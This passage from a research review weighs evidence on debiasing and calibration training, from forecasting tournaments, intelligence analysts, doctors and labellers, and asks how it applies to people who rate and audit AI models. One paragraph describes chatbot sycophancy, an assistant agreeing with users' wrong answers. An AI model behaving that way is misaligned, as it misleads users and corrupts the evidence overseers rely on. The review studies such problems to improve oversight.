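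Students chose their own training sessions, so the better decision-makers might have trained earlier. To check, Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades and scores on a reasoning test. They also compared students who trained within about a day before the exercise with those who trained within about a day after it. The difference remained in both analyses, though the second included only 50 students.

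The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Of the 57 students who had played six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues report that this did not differ significantly from the 57% among students who had played within the previous 11 days. But it was also not clearly different from the 72% among untrained students. The 95% interval for that 9-point gap runs from about −6 to 24 points, so the result is consistent with both a lasting effect and no lasting effect.

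It is also unclear what the trained students did differently. They wrote fewer arguments for racing than the untrained students did, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, but not significantly more against it. Both groups used the temperature data about equally, which is odd if the game had taught the trained students to look for the missing evidence. They may have just become more cautious. They were less confident, although the analysis suggested that this did not explain their choices. A second exercise, in which the data favoured racing, would help show whether the training made students more cautious or better at weighing evidence.

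PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that the finding comes from a single field experiment and needs to be replicated in other settings.

### What two reviews found

Korteling and colleagues searched for bias-reduction experiments that either tested people at least two weeks after training or measured a real change of behaviour in another setting. They kept 12 of 52 articles, and 11 of those tested games or videos. Only the racing experiment met their standard for transfer. They concluded that there was too little evidence that such training would help people much in real life, and called for follow-ups of at least a year.

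The review's verdict on transfer is slightly too harsh in one respect. It takes the 19% in the racing experiment as the share of students who showed transfer, and calls that too low to be substantial. The figure means that trained students were 19% less likely to choose wrongly than untrained students, 72% of whom did so. The review also covered only experiments on named biases, which excluded Fong and Nisbett's. So there is somewhat more evidence on statistical lessons than the review's count suggests, but hardly any of it comes from people at work.

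Two of the 12 articles tested lessons close to what overseers need. Aczel and colleagues taught people to spot what different situations have in common, instead of teaching them the definitions of biases. Four weeks later, the training had slightly improved a combined score for sample size, base rates, regression and covariation, but not the score for any one of them. When asked whether the training had ever changed a decision, 58% said yes, compared with 32% of those who had learned definitions. People's memories of their own decisions are weak evidence, but this difference is consistent with the test result.

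Lee and colleagues compared a slideshow, a game and the two together. All three reduced neglect of base rates and sample size at first. After four weeks, only the combination had kept its full effect.

The largest review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 trials that measured how often people committed biases, the average effect was 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39) on a scale almost identical to d. At that size, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average effect, and the effects of individual programmes could vary far more.

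Even this modest figure may be too high. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. There were also some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. Swaryandini and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the learning carries over outside the classroom.

*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the review team's informal account of the review, reports that games did better than lectures and that practice with immediate feedback seemed to matter most. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) adds that training on a range of biases helped most. These comparisons are mostly between different trials, and a team that can afford to build a game may also teach better in other ways. The review itself is more cautious and calls for more research on which teaching methods work best.

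Its results for particular biases partly conflict with the other evidence. Training hardly reduced confirmation bias, although studies of several games that mainly targeted it reported success. Representativeness was also hard to change, yet lessons on base rates with tree diagrams produced large gains that lasted for weeks. This may be because a tree gives people a procedure for reaching the right answer, while a lesson about a bias often only describes the mistake. The tests for tree lessons are also easier, because the problems supply all the numbers and have one correct answer.

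### Choosing examples and repeating the lesson

Fong and Nisbett's results support training overseers with examples from their own work. Two weeks after training, more than half of the gain came from having trained on the same subject as the test. An auditor who has practised on transcripts and test reports is more likely to recognise 300 runs of one scenario as a small sample than one who has practised on examples about athletes.

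But a developer's own examples can be too narrow. Someone trained only on chat transcripts may fail to recognise the same problem in a coding agent's logs a month later. It is probably safest to take examples from several kinds of evidence and ask the same questions about each, such as what the sample is and what it is a sample of. Mixing the problems, as the critical thinking course did, would also give trainees practice noticing which rule applies.

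How much retention matters depends on the job. Raters hired online for one afternoon don't have time to forget the lesson, so they can take it just before the work, when people are best at applying it to other subjects. Auditors and red-teamers who stay for months will need reminders.

Experiments on repeating a lesson had mixed results. Korteling and colleagues describe two studies by Clegg and colleagues in which people played a game either once or twice, 7 to 12 days apart. In both studies, the second session's benefit to retention appeared only after 8 or 12 weeks, and in one of them it appeared for only one of three biases. A developer that tested its staff straight after a refresher might therefore wrongly conclude that it had not helped. Veinott and colleagues, however, found no benefit from repeated play.

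No study has compared refresher schedules for overseers, so any schedule is partly guesswork. Transfer to a new subject weakened within two weeks, and people who learned Bayes' formula lost most of their skill within five weeks. A first refresher after one to two weeks and another after about two months would be a reasonable start. The developer could then lengthen the gaps for people who still solve new problems correctly.

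Refreshers should consist of problems with feedback, because remembering a definition is a poor sign of skill. In *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Video Game*, Bessarabova and colleagues followed players of a game about the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. Eight weeks later, the players had forgotten some of what they had learned about this bias, but they showed less of it than before. Rhodes and colleagues found that a video taught definitions better than games did but often reduced bias less. Some auditors could therefore pass a quiz on terms such as "base rate" and still misread a flag, while others could fail the quiz but read the flag correctly.

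## What forecaster training achieved

Most follow-up tests of training use problems that the researchers wrote and already know the answers to. Forecasting tournaments were a harder test because people who took a short lesson at the start had to use it for months, on questions about world events that nobody could yet answer.

### A tournament and its scoring rule

IARPA, the US intelligence body that funded BARD, ran four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team recruited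 volunteers and tested ways of making them more accurate, including a short lesson.

The organisers measured accuracy with the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps for all the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gave Serbia a 25% chance of becoming a candidate in time, and so a 75% chance of not doing so. Serbia missed the deadline, so the score is:

(0.25 − 0)² + (0.75 − 1)² = 0.125

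If Serbia had made it, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score. Forecasters could change their minds until a question closed, and their score for it was the average of their daily scores while it was open.

The rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who correctly believes an event is 75% likely can expect a score of 0.375 by saying so. Exaggerating to 95% would improve the score three times out of four, but hurt it so much the fourth time that the expected score worsens to 0.455.

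### What the trainees learned

The lesson never took more than an hour. By the third year it had ten parts, whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) classes the first six as probabilistic reasoning and the last four as political reasoning. By a stricter standard, only three of the ten are mainly statistical.

| Part | What it taught | Statistical? |
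|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Start from how often similar events happen | Yes |
| Hunt for information | Look for the right facts | No |
| Adjust and update | Change a forecast as far as new evidence warrants | Yes |
| Mathematical models | Use statistical models where they exist | Yes |
| Post-mortems | Review forecasts once the answer is known | No |
| Select questions | Put effort where it will help most | No |
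| Know the power players | Learn who has influence and what they want | No |
| Norms | Learn how institutions work | No |
| Other perspectives | Look for other political views | No |
| Wildcards | Allow for accidents and surprises | Partly |

The lesson covered base rates, which it called comparison classes. It also covered averaging independent estimates, but none of its ten parts dealt with estimates that share a source.

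The project tested two lessons in its first year. One, CHAMP, was mostly statistical and covered comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and common biases. The other taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. It included only a little probability. The team merged the two in the second year and added the political material in the third.

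### Four years of results

Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a lesson or to a control group that got none. The table covers people who worked alone, with the number of people in brackets. The last column shows how often a forecaster with perfectly judged confidence would have to be right to get each score. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used this method for these tournaments.

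| Year and lesson | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CHAMP | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% | 70% to 74% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% | 70% to 74% |
| 2, merged | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% | 73% to 78% |
| 3, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% | 78% to 80% |
| 4, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% | 74% to 77% |

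Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, although their table gives 12% for the second year. An improvement of that size is like being right two to five more times in every hundred. It would be hard to notice in a single forecast, where it amounts to having given 59% instead of 56% to an event that happened.

But forecasters did not differ much from one another, so a small gain moved people a fair way up the rankings. The effect sizes come to roughly 0.3 to 0.6, which would put the average trained person ahead of 61% to 73% of untrained people.

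The scenario lesson did as well as CHAMP in this comparison. Mellers and colleagues, who also counted people working in teams, found CHAMP somewhat better. In both analyses, the scenario lesson produced much of the gain while teaching little statistics, so the tournament is weaker evidence for statistical training than it first appears. Any lesson that makes people stop and question their first answer may provide some of the benefit.

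The four results show a benefit that lasted through a tournament of about nine months. Trainees took the lesson at the start of a tournament and could reread it at any time. The results do not show that one lesson lasted four years. The team revised the lesson each year, and returning volunteers stayed in the same group, so those in the trained group apparently got a new version every year. Among newcomers, the gains were 10%, 3% and 7% in the last three years. None was statistically significant alone, but a rough pooling of the three suggests that a first lesson helped.

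Dropout could have made the lesson look more effective than it was. Chang and colleagues excluded anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year, because such people probably had not taken the task seriously, but the lesson itself might affect who keeps going. Mellers and colleagues report that the first year began with an average of 177 people in each experimental group. If the groups were about equal in size, the rule removed around a third of the trained people and only a seventh of the untrained. In the second year, though, each group began with slightly more than 200 people and the rule removed very few. The gain was largest that year, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

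### Which parts helped, and whom

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which parts of the lesson they had used in explaining a forecast. Only using comparison classes was associated with significantly better scores. Looking for other perspectives was associated with worse scores, and so were post-mortems, probably because people hold them after a mistake.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach overseers about base rates, but the evidence is not strong. People chose which boxes to tick, and better forecasters may have been more inclined to use comparison classes. Explanations with a ticked box also scored slightly worse on average than trained forecasters' explanations without one. Chang and colleagues treated all 6,714 explanations as independent, although many came from the same people and concerned the same events.

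Practice helped when people returned to the same question, and trained forecasters did this more often. They made 1.58 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.35 in the control group, and 4.27 compared with 1.90 in the third. Chang and colleagues' estimates suggest that this extra updating explained roughly a fifth of the training's benefit in those two years, but they found no significant effect of this kind in the other two. Untrained volunteers who returned for a second year were no more accurate than untrained newcomers.

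Forecasters who did better on tests of numeracy and reasoning were more accurate in every year. But after the first year, ability made no detectable difference to how much people gained from the lesson. That is somewhat encouraging for a developer whose raters vary in ability, although nearly all these volunteers had a university degree. Training, updating, ability and motivation together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

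### Teams, selection and pooling

The lesson was one of the project's smaller successes. The scores below are for forecasts made in the second year, during the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Brier score | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained | 0.39 | 73% |
| Individuals, trained | 0.36 | 76% |
| Teams, untrained | 0.32 | 80% |
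| Teams, trained | 0.28 | 83% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 89% |

Working in a team helped about twice as much as the lesson. Team members discussed their reasons on a shared website and saw one another's news articles. They had also learned to explain and criticise forecasts, and that extra training may account for part of the teams' advantage.

The researchers put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, together in elite teams. Their lead over ordinary teams was larger than the gain from either training or teamwork. Selection explains only part of that lead, because superforecasters also had better teammates and worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

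The project then combined everyone's forecasts by computer. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a formula that averaged the forecasts on a scale of odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and usually pushed the result away from 50%. For example, squaring the odds would turn an average of 70% into about 84%. The push makes sense when each forecaster knows something the others don't, because together they have more evidence than any one of them. If they had all read the same article, it would be correlation neglect. The project estimated the size of the push from past questions.

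The pooled forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. Some of that lead probably came from better forecasters rather than the formula, but 60% is still far above the lesson's 6 to 12%. An organisation that can ask many people the same question may gain more by combining their answers well than by training each of them.

### Steadier rather than wiser

The lesson was meant to correct biases such as ignoring base rates, but a later analysis, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), suggests that it mostly had a different effect. The paper distinguishes three reasons why one group of forecasters might be more accurate than another, and illustrates them with coins.

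A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters must give the probability of two heads. If they know nothing else, their best answer is 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.375.

- A forecaster with information has seen the first toss. The answer is 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and the expected score improves to 0.25.
- A biased forecaster thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The answer is always 36%, which is too high, and the expected score is 0.40.
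- A noisy forecaster has seen a toss of some other coin and mistakes it for the first toss. The answers are again 50% or 0%, and their average is correct, but they have nothing to do with the outcome. The expected score is 0.50, which is worse than knowing nothing.

Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to forecasts made 30 days before the answers were known. Among people who worked alone, training cut the average Brier score by about 7%. Less noise accounted for 6.2 percentage points of that cut, less bias for 0.8, and better information for none. Among people in teams, training cut the score by about 12%, and less noise accounted for 10 points. Teamwork and the selection of superforecasters also worked mainly by reducing noise, but they reduced bias and improved information more than training did.

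"Bias" here means only a steady tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. In the model, overconfidence counts as noise, because random errors push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. So the finding is compatible with Mellers and colleagues' report that training reduced overconfidence. The noise term could also absorb patterns that the model leaves out, although Satopää and colleagues tested for this with simulated data.

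The researchers offer two explanations for the steadier forecasts. Trained people may translate a hunch into a number more consistently because they understand that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Starting from a base rate may also make their first guesses vary less. Both would help an auditor, who might otherwise call the same evidence "unlikely" one day and "very unlikely" another. But an auditor can judge consistently and still overlook a hidden assumption or a missing set of transcripts, and training removed only about an eighth of the error that noise caused.

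Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. If a developer already averages many raters' answers, there may be little noise left for training to remove. Such training would then be more useful to an auditor who works alone.

### Learning to be less sure

Later studies tested professionals rather than volunteers. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them students at defence colleges in North America and Europe. When the officials called a statement 90% likely to be true, it was true 58% of the time. Those answers would have had an average Brier score of about 0.69, so the officials would have done better on these statements by always answering 50%.

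Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. Such a short lesson could work because nearly all the officials made the same mistake. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by being less certain of every judgement, so they did not need to learn which of their judgements were weak.

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, show the limits of brief training. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours with repeated practice and feedback. In one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's true population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and improved after it. In the other task, they judged statements about which of two cities was larger. They were already too unsure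 of their answers before the course, and they became even less sure after it.

Improvement on one task also did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had become less confident in general, not better at knowing when they were right. The study had no control group, and it cannot show whether the change lasted because most analysts took the second test within days of the course. Kelly and Mandel also cite studies by Sharp and colleagues and by Doussau and colleagues in which feedback did not improve people's confidence judgements.

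A developer would therefore need to know whether its overseers are overconfident or underconfident before teaching them to be less sure. This may depend on the setting. The officials Friedman surveyed were overconfident, but he cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which were underconfident. When failures are rare, even a small shift toward less certainty across all estimates could do harm. For example, if an auditor correctly estimated several risks at 0.1% and then raised them all to 5% to be less certain, the new estimates would be fifty times too high.

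### A structured method that did not help

Intelligence agencies have long tried to improve judgement in a different way, by teaching analysts step-by-step procedures. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, US law required analysts to use such procedures. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2.

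The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the fewest points against it. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation (2 each) and a fifth strongly contradicts it (−2). Another explanation has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. An analyst using ACH would choose the second, although hardly anything supports it. ACH also has no step for base rates. Dhami (2019) notes that it will depart from Bayes' rule when some explanations were much more likely than others from the start.

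In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH on 50 British analysts. They randomly assigned half to take their agency's ACH course and use the method, and let the other half work however they liked. The analysts had to estimate which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew how common each tribe was (5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population) and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

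The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which characteristics were informative, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the control group's. The method seems to have helped them examine the evidence but not combine it. The problem may be ACH rather than training in general, since Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysts improved after learning to use frequency trees.

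Correcting the analysts' answers with simple arithmetic worked much better than training. Many analysts gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%. For example, an analyst might answer 20%, 25%, 65% and 40%, which adds up to 150%. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 13%, 17%, 43% and 27%, which is much closer to the correct answer, even though the analyst's reasoning has not improved. Mandel and colleagues used a more refined correction of this kind and then averaged the analysts' answers. Together the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

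That figure can't be compared directly with the tournament's percentages, because it measures distance from a calculated answer rather than from real events. The experiment also used one invented problem that supplied every number. ACH might do better when analysts have to come up with their own explanations, but its supporters would need to show that it does.

### From forecasters to overseers

The tournament's forecasters differed from most overseers in ways that probably made training easier. They volunteered, completed about two hours of tests to get in, and in the fourth year spent about four hours a week on their forecasts. A rater who has a few minutes for each answer could hardly look up a comparison class for every one, though a red-teamer or an auditor might.

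Forecasters also saw their Brier scores and their rank within their group. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues list long delays before feedback among the conditions that make such skills hard to learn. Many auditors are worse off, because nobody may ever learn whether a risk they called "low" was low. Intelligence work has a similar problem. Friedman reports that even the idea that someone could measure their accuracy was new to every group of officials he worked with.

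Trained and untrained forecasters both received feedback, so feedback can't explain the gap between them. The lesson might still need feedback to work. The project didn't test this, because no group took the lesson without receiving scores. But in Chang and colleagues' data, trained forecasters were already more accurate at the beginning of the tournament year, before most questions had closed, which suggests that the lesson doesn't depend entirely on feedback.

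Knowing one outcome would not help an auditor much anyway. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at the base rate, about 20%, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers counted this as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question and untrained individuals 1.31, where a higher score is worse. Judged on this question alone, the training did harm. Its benefit appeared only over dozens of questions, and an auditor may deliver only a few verdicts a year.

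The questions also involved much less extreme probabilities than the ones that worry auditors most. According to AI Impacts, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. For very rare events, careful and careless forecasts get almost the same Brier score. If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, an auditor who says so can expect a score of 0.001998, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.002.

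Competition can make this worse. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters became too sure that nothing would change in the last days before a question closed. They suspect that some gave forecasts of 0% in order to win, because rounding a small risk down to zero improves the score almost every time. A developer that ranked its auditors by Brier score would give them the same reason to ignore rare dangers.

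## Training and other remedies tried with people who judge AI

No published trial seems to have taught statistical reasoning to raters, red-teamers or auditors and then measured how well they judged a model. In the closest trials, researchers taught people, mostly users rather than overseers, where a particular model fails or how chatbots work in general. Other researchers changed the task instead of training people.

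In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues gave people short lessons in telling GPT-3's writing from human writing. Untrained people did no better than chance, and the best lesson raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) proposed adapting psychologists' methods for reducing bias to data labelling, with steps before, during and after the task. It also recommended that researchers measure the money and time these steps take and the burnout they cause.

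### Teaching people where a model fails

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, come nearest to a lesson in base rates. They studied a method that sorts a model's past answers by type, finds the types the model often gets wrong, and teaches people to avoid using the model for those. Whether a type is worth teaching depends on its coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in it, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in it divided by the number of right ones.

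Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 30 of the 60 questions about converting units. The coverage is 30% and the error ratio is 1. Someone who knows only the overall record would give an answer about units a 90% chance of being right, while someone who has learned the pattern would give it 50%. The lesson gives people a more relevant base rate without requiring them to calculate anything.

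Mozannar and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of teaching helped people classify images with a model's assistance but did not help them answer exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may correctly distrust an answer about law and still not know the right one. The teaching did help when they asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail on a question.

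Learning which kinds of problem a model tends to get wrong helps overseers even when they don't know the right answer, because they can pass doubtful answers to an expert. But this training becomes less useful as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five problem types with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, covering 11%, so a person who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of the other 89%. Automatic methods for finding the patterns also gave mixed results, and a new model may need new training.

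### Short lessons about AI

Lessons in AI literacy explain how chatbots work and why they make mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one such lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Half read a text that took about four minutes and covered how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction. Everyone then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

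The trained students used 49% of the wrong answers and the others used 56%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. But the trained students rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant.

Untrained students were about 2.3 times as likely to reject ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, while trained students were only 1.4 times as likely. The trained students apparently became more doubtful in general rather than better at spotting wrong answers, much like Kelly and Mandel's analysts. However, Puppart and Aru dropped five people for skimming the longer text, a design flaw that may have left the trained group with more careful readers.

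Other studies had better results. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Chiang and Yin found that people were less likely to rely on wrong advice after a short warning that a model's accuracy drops on data unlike what it has seen before. That warning is probably the most statistical of these lessons, because it is about sampling. However, both studies used simulated AI advice rather than a chatbot's fluent answers.

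Another kind of lesson addresses sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. If people reveal their own answer before asking for the chatbot's, its agreement is not independent evidence. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people solve ranking problems about survival, alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after a lesson in writing prompts. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but some errors from the conversation still appeared in its answers. The lesson improved the evidence people got from the assistant, which a lesson in probability alone might not do.

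*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that school pupils who had attended a brief workshop accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions during a science task. Both habits are useful for a red-teamer, but the pupils were learning to use a chatbot rather than to judge one.

People's own reports of what they learned from training are a poor guide to how well they judge AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who role-played a language model's training rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 others rated theirs, with an effect size of about 0.6. Puppart and Aru's trained students also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they then rejected more of its correct answers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent, and these later trials fit that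 description.

### Doctors who had taken a course

A four-minute lesson may be too short. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, studied 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

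Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors did no harm on the three patients with correct advice, the doctors lost about 28 points on the three with wrong advice. Even that figure includes doctors who never looked at the suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

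The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune. It can't show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors, who might have lost 14 points or 30.

Expertise gives more protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

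Statistics could have given the radiologists one reason for caution, since ten correct ratings in a row, even from a random sample, are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. But they had to read the mammograms to find out which ratings were wrong.

### When nearly everything is fine

These lessons did not address the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare, as they are in most monitoring work. Wolfe and colleagues found this effect even among newly trained airport screeners.

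*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection, a theory that separates how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones from how much evidence the person demands before calling a case bad. The paper recommends training that directs attention to relevant clues. This would improve people's ability to tell the cases apart, but the prevalence effect comes largely from how much evidence they demand.

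Raters are partly right to demand more evidence. If 1 transcript in 100 is bad, a clue with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the chance that a transcript is bad to only 4%, so a rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call it fine. A rater who learned to use base rates perfectly would do this and miss many of the bad transcripts.

Developers usually don't want the fewest total mistakes, because a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the rater should flag anything with more than a 5% chance of being bad. A lesson on base rates would therefore also have to teach raters how to set this threshold, or raters could report a probability and let the developer set the threshold.

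### Changing the feedback and correcting the answers

Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested three such changes to the task in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (March 2026). Their labellers looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells rather than judging AI outputs, but the problem of rare targets is the same.

The first analysis used existing data from students who had been told what share of the images was cancerous. When the share was 10%, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. If each person is more likely to miss a case than to catch it, a majority vote of a larger group will miss it more often. For example, if nine people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of missing a case, their majority will miss it 73% of the time.

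The main experiment involved 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. A third of the images people saw came from a separate set with known answers, and they got feedback only on those. Of the other images, 20% were cancerous. The share of feedback images that were cancerous was 20% for some people and 50% for others. Half of the groups answered yes or no, and half gave a probability.

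Raising the share of cancerous feedback images to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, leaving the two much more evenly balanced. Seeing more cancerous cells made people more willing to call a cell cancerous, without their needing to learn anything about prevalence.

Asking for probabilities barely changed individuals' yes-or-no accuracy, but it helped groups. When feedback used the real mix, averaging nine people's probabilities missed many fewer cancerous cells than a vote among nine people who had answered yes or no. Averaging lets one confident "yes" outweigh two hesitant answers of 45%, which a vote would count as two full votes for "no".

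The third change was to correct the probabilities with a formula:

corrected odds = b × (stated odds)^a

The numbers a and b come from the images with known answers. Epping and colleagues first fitted them for each person. They then averaged nine people's corrected answers and fitted the formula again to the averages. The table shows the results with feedback at the real mix of 20%.

| Who answered, and how | Misses | False alarms |
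|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people voting yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected one by one | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected one by one and then as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person's judgments, which is roughly what an ideal calibration lesson would do, increased missed cancers by half. In 1,000 images, an uncorrected person would make about 150 to 200 errors, including 70 to 80 missed cancers, while a corrected person would make about 140, including nearly 120 missed cancers. Total errors fall because the correction adjusts judgments to the low base rate, but misses rise because an uncertain person's corrected estimate rarely exceeds 50%. Epping and colleagues add that a correction based on one person's few feedback images can be unstable and go too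 far.

Correcting the group's average solved this. Before the correction, images with an average answer of about 36% were cancerous about 75% of the time. The uncorrected average was too cautious, as in the forecasting tournaments, so the correction moved it further from the base rate.

The gains carried over to image-recognition models that Epping and colleagues trained on the labels. The model trained on nine-person votes missed 24% of cancerous cells, and the model trained on labels with the group correction missed the fewest.

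An AI company could plant known bad transcripts among the ordinary ones in a similar way. If a third of the transcripts raters read were there for feedback, and half of those were bad, about one transcript in six would be bad even if real misbehaviour were very rare. But raters would spend a third of their time on transcripts whose answers the company already knew. The planted transcripts would also have to resemble the real ones, and nobody has shown that this method works when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 5.

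### Helping raters and dividing the work

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked raters recruited online to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

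The AI fact-checker was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The study therefore used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and the raters' majority verdict when it was not.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
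| Majority of raters (5.5 per sentence on average) | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, majority of raters otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance for raters judging the hard sentences. Only one improved accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were more accurate than unaided raters (79.3% against 71.3%), and when it was wrong, they did no worse. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

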